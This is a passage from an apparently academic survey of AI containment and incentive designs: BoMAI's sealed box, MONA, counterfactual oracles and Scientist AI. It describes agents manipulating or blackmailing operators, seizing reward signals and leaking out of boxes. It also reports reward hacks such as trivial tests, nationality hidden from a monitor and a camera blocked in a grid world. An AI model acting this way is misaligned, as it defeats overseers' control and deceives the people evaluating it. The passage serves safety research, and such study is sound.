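Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently for realistic hypothesis classes. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested training a population of neural networks and checking how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave very similarly, so they may all make the same mistake. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider such an ensemble a possible first step, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes could occur unless there is a strong argument that it covers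 all the relevant hypotheses.

Robots already use simpler versions of this imitator. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when an ensemble of policies disagrees or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. ThriftyDAgger depends on both measures being accurate. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that rules with a fixed uncertainty threshold query the mentor too rarely in dangerous states, which lets errors persist. Its method learns when to ask and directs queries to the states where the robot's actions differ most from the mentor's.

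A related design for generative models doesn't need any of its hypotheses to be true. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from k models, of which at least s are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains.

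The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If two of three models each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an unsafe answer and R is 10, the bound is 1 in 100,000, whatever the third model does. If the distributions of the two safe models overlap by 20 percent, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35 percent for R = 10 and 0.5 percent for R = 50.

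In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time, whereas the algorithm never did. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. This case was easy because the bad source gave its own picture a probability of one, which made the picture stand out. Language models often overlap very little on long answers, so the algorithm would usually abstain on them. The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't cover harm that builds up over many interactions.

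*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains half as often. After R rejections, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities.

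## Resetting episodes and sealing the agent in a box

An imitator has little chance of outperforming its mentor, but an agent that maximises reward has a reason to take control of the reward signal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a reward maximiser that is meant to lack this reason. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room with a human operator and plans only for the rewards of the current episode.

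The agent's actions are short texts on a screen. After each one, the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and pressing the button that opens it ends the episode. Before the door unlocks, the computer assigns a reward of 0 to every remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again. Each episode also has a time limit.

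### Why outside influence comes too late

During an episode, the agent can influence only what is in the room, including the operator. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the computer has recorded all the episode's rewards. Outside events may still change the rewards of later episodes, but the agent ignores those rewards when it plans.

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step for honest work, while a plan to take over its reward signal would earn nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that. Over 10,000 steps, the plan earns 9,900 and honest work earns 6,000. With 100-step episodes in the sealed room, the takeover can't begin until the operator leaves. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after step 40, it loses the 36 in reward it would have earned from 60 more steps of honest work, and nothing that happens outside can make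 up for that loss.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if power over the outside world would not help it obtain reward. The argument depends on both the short horizon and the sealed room. An agent that also valued reward from later episodes could gain by sending the operator out with instructions. If messages could leave the room, an accomplice might change the reward before the episode ended.

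Many regret bounds assume that the world returns to its starting state after each episode, but BoMAI's episodes reset only the reward total. An operator the agent has misled may still be misled in the next episode, and the agent's world-models can depend on the whole history.

### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor, who is not the operator, sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The designer chooses an exploration constant η, and the agent repeats these steps:

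1. Find the world-model with the highest posterior weight.
2. Calculate how much information a mentor-run episode would provide on average about the environment and the mentor's policy, using the same measure as Inq.
3. With a probability of η times this expected gain, or 1 if the product is larger, let the mentor choose every action in the episode.
4. Otherwise, follow the plan with the highest expected reward for the episode according to the world-model from step 1.
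5. Update the weights of the world-models by Bayes' rule. Update the weights of the mentor policies only if the mentor ran the episode.

Suppose the agent has two equally weighted world-models, and an episode with the mentor would show which one is true. The expected information gain is 0.69 nats, so with η = 0.1 the mentor takes over with probability 6.9 percent. If the weights are already 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is 0.056 nats and the probability falls to about 0.6 percent.

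Unlike Inq, which runs its own experiments and fell into traps in simulations, BoMAI leaves experiments to a mentor who may know which ones are dangerous. But the mentor doesn't check the agent's other plans. From the first episode, BoMAI usually acts on its most probable world-model, even if that model has only slightly more weight than the others.

### Why exploration fades

Let p be the probability that the mentor runs a given episode, and G the expected information gain if the mentor does. By the exploration rule, p is at most ηG, so G is at least p/η. Since the mentor runs the episode with probability p, the episode's overall expected gain is at least p · G, which is at least p²/η.

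The agent can't gain information forever. Each hypothesis pairs a world-model with a mentor policy, and the log of its posterior weight can rise by at most ln(1/w) in total, which is also the passive bound for that hypothesis. The prior-weighted average of this limit is the prior's entropy, Ent(w). The sum of p² over all episodes, averaged over the prior, is therefore at most η · Ent(w).

As in Hutter's theorem for Bayes-optimal agents, moving from this average to one particular truth divides the limit by the truth's prior weight. Here that weight is w(π) · w(μ), where w(π) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy and w(μ) that of the true environment:

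E[p₁² + p₂² + …] ≤ η · Ent(w)/(w(π) · w(μ)).

If the entropy is 30 nats, η = 0.1 and both weights are 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 3 × 10¹². Since no squared probability exceeds 1, the mentor could run all of the first three trillion episodes without violating the theorem.

This limit on squares doesn't cap the total number of episodes the mentor runs, and neither does the limit on the cautious imitator's cubed query probabilities. If the sum of squares is at most S, the mentor runs at most √(S · n) of the first n episodes in expectation. In the example, this guarantees that the mentor's expected share of episodes is below 1 percent only after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

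Cohen and colleagues use this result to prove that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as its mentor. With probability one, any shortfall between the agent's expected reward for an episode and the mentor's tends to zero. The proof has three steps:

- If the most probable world-model kept making errors of a fixed size about what happens when the mentor is in control, an episode with the mentor would keep being informative. The exploration probability would then stay above some positive number at those times, and the sum of its squares would be infinite. The model's predictions for the mentor's policy must therefore converge to the truth.
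- Its predictions for the agent's own plans also converge, by a theorem of Hutter's about predicting with the single most probable hypothesis.
- The agent always picks the plan that its model values most, so the plan's value under the model is never below the mentor's. Since both values converge to the true ones, the plan can't remain worse than the mentor's policy by a fixed amount.

The theorem requires both the true environment and the mentor's true policy to have positive prior weight, and it gives no rate. Suppose η is 0.1, the posterior weight of the true pair never falls below one half, and the model's probability for one possible course of a mentor's episode is off by ten percentage points. The proof then guarantees only that the mentor takes over with a probability of at least 1.6 in a million. Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem does not account for permanent damage the agent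 has already done.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because people don't learn everything they could from what they observe. They suggest that, given enough relevant data, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if the mentor knew little about cancer. Once its performance was satisfactory, the developers could dismiss the mentor, though they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

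### Two models of the same reward

The causal argument is about how the room works, but the agent plans with a model it has to learn. Suppose that in one model the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is the number stored in a memory cell of the computer. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change.

However, they can lead to different plans. Under the memory-cell model, the agent might do best by persuading the operator to start something outside the box that later overwrites the cell. If the program for this model were one bit shorter, an ordinary universal prior would give it twice the weight of the other model. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so that bit could determine what it does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a favourable causal diagram doesn't by itself ensure that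 an agent behaves well.

### A prior that penalises memory

Their remedy is a prior that favours models in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode. Each world-model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, it reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can change only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything.

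A model in which the operator's entry is the reward can wait until the episode ends to compute what happens outside. The memory-cell model has to output the episode's rewards before then, so during the episode it must simulate what the operator will do afterward. Cohen and colleagues expect this to take more memory.

The prior weight of a model contains a factor of β^s, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and s is the memory available during an episode. In the 2019 version, s was ℓ, the number of memory cells, so a model could have avoided the penalty by storing information in the internal states of its program. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) added the base-2 logarithm of the number of internal states to s, because doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one more cell. With β = 0.1, needing 12 more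 cells than a rival reduces a model's prior weight by an extra factor of a trillion.

The penalty also reduces the weight of the true environment. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/4 divides its weight by about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ignoring normalisation. The passive bound rises by 693 nats, and the limit on exploration becomes about 10³⁰¹ times as large. A real room with a person in it would need far more than 1,000 cells. A stronger penalty on dangerous models therefore greatly weakens the guarantee about the mentor's workload.

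#### What counts as benign

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if it meets two conditions:

- The rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world, whatever actions the agent takes.
- This feature doesn't depend on any effect that the current episode's actions have on the outside world.

The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the final content of the memory cell isn't, because the agent's actions could lead someone outside to change it. A model whose rewards match no feature of the world isn't benign either.

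Under the Space Requirements Assumption, any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough along the agent's own path needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. A model is accurate enough if the total variation distance between its predicted distribution over the whole future and the true one is below some small number ε.

Under this assumption, as β tends to zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models tends to one. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that need more memory than the true environment into a single hypothesis. The chance that this hypothesis's weight relative to the truth keeps returning to more than c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the truth starts with more than 100 times the hypothesis's weight, which a small enough β ensures, the chance that BoMAI never stops choosing these models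 is below 1 percent. The models BoMAI chooses also become accurate enough for the assumption to apply. BoMAI therefore eventually uses only accurate models that need no more memory than the truth, which are all benign under the assumption.

The assumption is open to doubt because it requires models to be accurate only for the agent's own behaviour. A model might save memory by getting the effects of untried actions in the room wrong, and use that memory to simulate something outside. The agent would then have no data against the model.

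#### The leaderboard check

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public list of programs that people had trained on standard control tasks. On 3 September 2019, they collected data for ten environments. For each environment, they selected the program with the narrowest neural network among those that used one and performed above the median. They used the width of the network's largest hidden layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables in the environment's state as a measure of the environment's size.

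Environments with more variables generally needed wider networks. The smallest widths were 20 units for an environment with two variables, 64 for one with six, and 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24 variables each. But an environment with three variables needed only 8 units.

This is weak evidence. The widths reflect what people happened to submit, not the minimum memory needed. More importantly, the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the room plus part of the outside world, whereas these ten environments were mostly unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues left the question open and suggested testing whether an environment takes more memory to model than one it fully contains, but they found no data on this.

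### Before the limit

The benignity theorem doesn't limit how many episodes may pass before the agent becomes unambitious, or how much harm it may do in them. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this period would be fairly safe. The agent never observes the outside world directly, so it should take a long time to learn enough to make elaborate plans there. It should learn much sooner that rewards stop when the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this in early episodes.

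Critics replied that malign hypotheses might control the agent before it became benign. Such a hypothesis wouldn't need a majority of the posterior weight, because BoMAI plans with whichever model has the most weight. The theorem also assumes that the episodes continue, but one catastrophe could end them. One critic suggested that the design needs either a guarantee for every episode or a limit on the total loss.

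### Leaks and persuasion

#### The physical room

Cohen and colleagues propose a box consisting of a glass chamber surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator enters replies and rewards by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The researchers argue that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and that a nation or a large company could afford the box.

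Vibrations are the hardest leak to stop, because something solid has to hold up the glass chamber. The proposed support would damp the vibrations and then add enough random noise to hide what remains. Cohen and colleagues also consider neutrinos, which the operator's body blocks very slightly, and gravitational waves, but judge both negligible. Their argument assumes a complete list of the ways information can travel, so we can be no more confident in the seal than in the physics used to make that list.

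#### The operator

Even a perfect seal doesn't stop the operator from carrying the agent's influence outside after the episode. BoMAI has no incentive either to cause harm there or to avoid it. For example, it might obtain high rewards by manipulating the operator's mind, and the operator would still be affected after leaving the room. This is compatible with a benign world-model because the manipulation takes place in the room.

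In less extreme cases, the agent earns reward for convincing answers, which may be false. Cohen and colleagues think developers can fix this by trial and error, as long as the deception doesn't lead to a catastrophe. For instance, if a proposal turns out to be faulty, operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument against its replacement, to get better at judging later proposals. This works only for questions whose answers the operators can assess within an episode.

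They also consider blackmail a more serious concern. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the box unless it received a high reward. They answer that the operator can make any such threat empty by doing nothing outside afterwards, since the agent can act there only through the operator. This depends on the operator recognising the threat and keeping to that decision.

Two variants are meant to produce correct answers rather than convincing ones. In the first, two agents in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the second, the operator ends each episode by estimating the probability of a future event. The agent tries to maximise the expected log score of this estimate, and it predicts the event as if its own actions had no effect on the outcome. This gives the agent an incentive to inform the operator without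 giving it one to cause the event.

#### The cost of planning

Participants in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's forum post about the design, also debated how useful such an agent would be for the computation it needs. With two possible actions per step, exact planning for an episode of m steps takes about 2ᵐ evaluations of the world-model, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Finding the most probable model is harder still, since the agent has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

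Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI is impractical. They compare it to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing board games, which was also impractical for difficult games but came before programs such as AlphaZero. They hope developers can later give a practical system the features that make BoMAI unambitious. The proof depends on the exact posterior weights and the memory penalty, so it would not automatically apply to such a system.

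### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a practical training method that uses a short horizon without a sealed room. The method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up a situation that later earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the current reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

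immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the reward hack. An action that merely prepares one earns no extra approval unless it seems useful for some other reason.

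Farquhar and colleagues give a causal argument about MONA that is much like the one for BoMAI. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could obtain more reward by controlling that quantity directly. They prove that a MONA agent has control incentives only on the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has them on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, as BoMAI may gain by misleading the operator.

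#### Three experiments

In each experiment, both methods used the same reward signals. They differed in how far back a reward could influence earlier actions.

**Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that very simple code could pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

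Another model rewrote artificial loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. In one case, the summary described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

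In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with considerable noise, at least one horizon still gave good results without the hack.

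#### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model complete the task after each summary, and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The trained model again hid the nationality in its summaries, because the fixed model used it to make more profitable decisions. This form of approval let later results reward the first step, as they could for BoMAI if its room were not fully sealed.

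They describe a range of ways to construct approval. One of the safest is for the overseer to approve only actions that would help in a plan the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive way is for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be to the agent, without observing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the task run to the end and rewards the result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval that depends more on results allows more inventive plans, but also more hacks that the overseer doesn't understand.

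#### What MONA can guarantee

If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would collect from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. BoMAI reaches its mentor's level only in the limit, but it doesn't need anyone to supply these approval values. MONA also has no counterpart to BoMAI's bound on exploration.

Farquhar and colleagues found no general proof that a short horizon prevents multi-step hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in the short term, and may then be able to complete the hack. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always increase reward. In a small example, an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. A trained model may also pursue goals that the training reward never encouraged,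 whereas BoMAI chooses its plans by an explicit calculation.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the board-game program AlphaGo that expert Go players at first took for a mistake. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time but recommended it for future systems whose behaviour people can't reliably evaluate.

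*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens in the camera task when a learned model replaces the ideal overseer. In the original team's data for neural-network agents, ordinarily trained agents used the hack in 91.5 percent of cases. MONA agents with ideal approval never used it and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict intended and hacked behaviour, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent again never used the hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. The learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent much, including how to hack.

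## Scoring predictions only where they had no effect

BoMAI's sealed room keeps the outside world from changing an episode's rewards, but people can read a published forecast and change the outcome before anyone scores it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. One way to keep this influence out of the training signal is to score a forecast only if nobody saw it.

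### When several forecasts come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability r that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5 · (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

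A forecast r is a fixed point if f(r) = r, so that it is still correct after publication. Here f has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table gives the expected log loss of several forecasts.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.442 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
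| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both exactly right and have the same expected loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. If the newspaper rewarded its AI for low log loss on published forecasts, the AI would do best by announcing about 97 percent. That forecast slightly overstates the danger, but it makes a run nearly certain and therefore easier to predict.

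The best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate even if there is only one fixed point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, the chance of an event is 70 percent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The only fixed point is 72.2 percent, where the forecast equals the resulting chance. But a forecast of 75 percent has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.2000 instead of 0.2006), even though the resulting chance is 72.5 percent.

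Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data. In the last example, 72.2 percent is stable and 75 percent is optimal.

Developers often respond to shifting data by retraining, choosing each new model as if the latest data would stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ measures the curvature of the loss, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Without this condition, retraining may never settle, or its result may depend on where it started. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of runs that the previous forecast produced, it ends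 up at 10 percent if its first forecast was below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it was above.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that convergence also holds for every online algorithm whose standard regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari objected to standard regret because it holds fixed the data that the learner's own choices produced. Low regret therefore leads to forecasts that fit their consequences, even when those consequences are bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest loss of all.

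### Changing the scoring rule

A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert whose forecasts have no influence maximises her expected score only by reporting her true beliefs. The log score and the quadratic score both have this property. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule keeps it in general when forecasts have influence. For every such rule, they construct a case with only one fixed point in which another forecast scores better, even though the world dampens the forecast's effect. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range.

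The size of the error depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose raising a yes-or-no forecast by one percentage point changes the true chance by at most L points. Under the quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast r then differs from the true chance by at most L · |r − ½|. With L = 0.2, that is up to 10 percentage points. In simulations with linear responses, errors reached the L · |r − ½| limit for L up to 0.5.

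For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired for any known L, but their stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy on forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents on forecasts near one half. They prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that ensures accuracy favours either the lowest or the highest fixed point, so the expert has a reason to bring about one outcome over another.

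### Hiding some of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid rewarding influence by removing it from the cases that count. An oracle, in this context, is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system can later measure, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which it can't change afterwards.
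3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The oracle can't predict the draw.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle that score as its reward.
5. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of the quantity in that case. This target doesn't depend on the answer, so the oracle never has several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. If the chance of a run is 20 percent when the newspaper publishes nothing, the oracle answers 20 percent.

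Paul Christiano calls the same idea counterfactual oversight in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The system acts first, and a random draw then determines whether that case becomes training data. The forum essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* similarly describes the oracle as a system that never stops learning and trains on a random sample of the cases it faces.

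### A bound for every round

This procedure extends the passive bound to rounds in which people read the answer, if we measure the error against the hidden-answer target. Suppose the oracle forecasts with a mixture and updates the mixture's weights only after rounds in which the answer is hidden. Let p be the probability of hiding an answer, and let hₜ be 1 if the answer is hidden in round t and 0 otherwise. Let dₜ be the KL divergence in round t between the mixture's forecast and the true distribution of the outcome if nobody reads that forecast, given everything that has happened so far.

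The single-term inequality applies to the sequence of hidden outcomes, so

E[h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …] ≤ ln(1/w).

The oracle fixes its answer before the draw, and the draw is independent of everything up to then. The expected value of hₜdₜ is therefore p times the expected value of dₜ. Dividing by p gives

E[d₁ + d₂ + …] ≤ ln(1/w)/p.

With w = 2⁻²⁰ and p = 0.01, the limit is about 1,390 nats over all rounds, a hundred times the passive bound. The oracle can announce 50 percent when the chance given a hidden answer is 80 percent in at most about 7,200 rounds in expectation, and the answer is hidden in about 72 of those. Hiding one answer in ten would reduce the limit to 139 nats but waste ten times as many answers.

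The oracle must answer before it can tell whether that answer will stay hidden. Otherwise, it could forecast well in the hidden rounds and give any answer in the others without adding to the first sum. Dividing by p would then be invalid.

Realizability also becomes easier to satisfy. In the earlier traffic example, no hypothesis that ignored the forecast could be true. If nobody sees the forecast, jams follow an ordinary pattern that a hypothesis can describe without reproducing the mixture. But answers people read in earlier rounds may still affect later outcomes, so the record must include those answers and the true hypothesis must account for their effects. The draw must also hide everything that carries the oracle's influence, including any diagnostic log through which hypotheses could gain weight.

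### What hidden scoring leaves out

The bound doesn't guarantee that an answer is still accurate once people read it. If the newspaper publishes the oracle's forecast of 20 percent, the chance of a run falls to 15.8 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if they hid the prediction, and 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted one if they published it. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

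Getting useful answers also depends on what people do in hidden rounds. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must test it when the draw hides the answer. They must not ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Separate organisations can cause this problem by accident. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that if several organisations run their own oracles and each decides by an independent random draw when to hide an answer, the other oracles' answers are usually public when one is hidden, and the oracles may learn from one another to make manipulative predictions. If two oracles each hide one answer in a hundred, both answers are hidden in only one round in 10,000. With a shared draw, both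 would be hidden in one round in a hundred.

The bound also does not limit the harm of a single bad answer. A malign hypothesis that controls the forecast might assign probability zero to the actual outcome of one important question. A passive predictor would rule out the hypothesis as soon as the outcome was known. With p = 0.01, there is a 99 percent chance that people read the false forecast and the oracle learns nothing from the outcome. If the hypothesis gave such a forecast every time, people would read 99 of them on average before the first hidden round ruled it out.

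Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design addresses this danger by allowing only answers from a list that people have judged safe. It doesn't hide answers, so its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. The designers must also reward each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise, two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer could combine harmless parts into a dangerous message.

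In the essay's comments, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a capable oracle might tamper with its score, since a physical machine computes it. Other commenters discussed whether training could produce an oracle that cares about later episodes. Such an oracle might use a published answer, which earns no score, to make later hidden questions easier. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't directly reward this, but a method that keeps whatever has done well over many episodes could. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike saw a similar difference when they added population-based training to gradient descent.

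### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a powerful AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, Scientist AI could predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect, which is close to the hidden-answer target.

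*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a formal version. Its predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements, given a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as somebody's claim. If a bank's director says the bank is sound, the record is evidence that the director said so, but it doesn't settle whether the bank is sound.

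Training must be consequence-invariant, which means developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause after release. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors on published forecasts. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the training objective penalises it for departing from the posterior, not for causing a particular outcome. Developers may later add observed outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, so one predictor's answers can influence its successor's data, but its own training run doesn't reward it for that influence.

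Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when any such relabelling is applied to the futures in both the question and the condition. They prove that the exact posterior has this property, which follows because the data belong to the past and the relabellings preserve the prior.

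For example, suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast for any forecast between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could steer the number towards +10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the number is lower and 25 percent whenever it is higher. With a suitable prior, relabelling up as down leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75 percent at −5 must therefore forecast 25 percent at +5. The steering predictor forecasts 75 percent at both, so it violates the condition. But a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it, because the relabelling leaves 0 unchanged. The condition only excludes preferences between futures that such a symmetry swaps.

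This approach doesn't need to hide any answers, but it has no counterpart to the ln(1/w)/p bound. Its accuracy argument applies only in the limit of enough data and computation. Besides realizability, the argument assumes that the data eventually determine everything about the true causal model that can be learned from observation, and that the trained predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

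### Choosing between self-fulfilling answers

Instead of pretending that nobody reads its answer, this version of Scientist AI predicts what would happen if the system released a particular answer. In causal terms, the release is an intervention, meaning that something outside the model sets the answer. The answer can change the predicted future but isn't evidence about the past. For a question y in context x, the released forecast q should satisfy

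q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, this condition gives the same three fixed points as before. Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses one by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. It would then publish 10 percent. If there is no fixed point, it can release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

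In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes a way to remove this choice. He also rejects the hidden-answer question, because anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true, although 80 percent only precariously. Any rule for picking one is a decision about her company, and a capable system might learn to exploit that rule.

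Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the chance of the event if the oracle reports the set C. Readers may settle on some smaller part C′ of the reported set, so Heitzig requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities produced by reactions to its subsets. This set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because enlarging a set can only add possible reactions. To find it, the oracle starts with the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, and records the resulting probability. It then repeatedly adds the probabilities produced by reactions to every subset of the set found so far. If f is continuous and the sets include their limits, this process converges to the answer.

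The smallest set is never empty, because it contains the probability that results from giving no answer. If the report has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. When the oracle may report only intervals, and readers' reactions satisfy a mild monotonicity condition, it reports the interval between the no-answer probability and the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. For the bank, repeated questioning moves the probability from 20 percent to 15.8, then to 12.9, and eventually to 10, so the oracle would report 10 to 20 percent.

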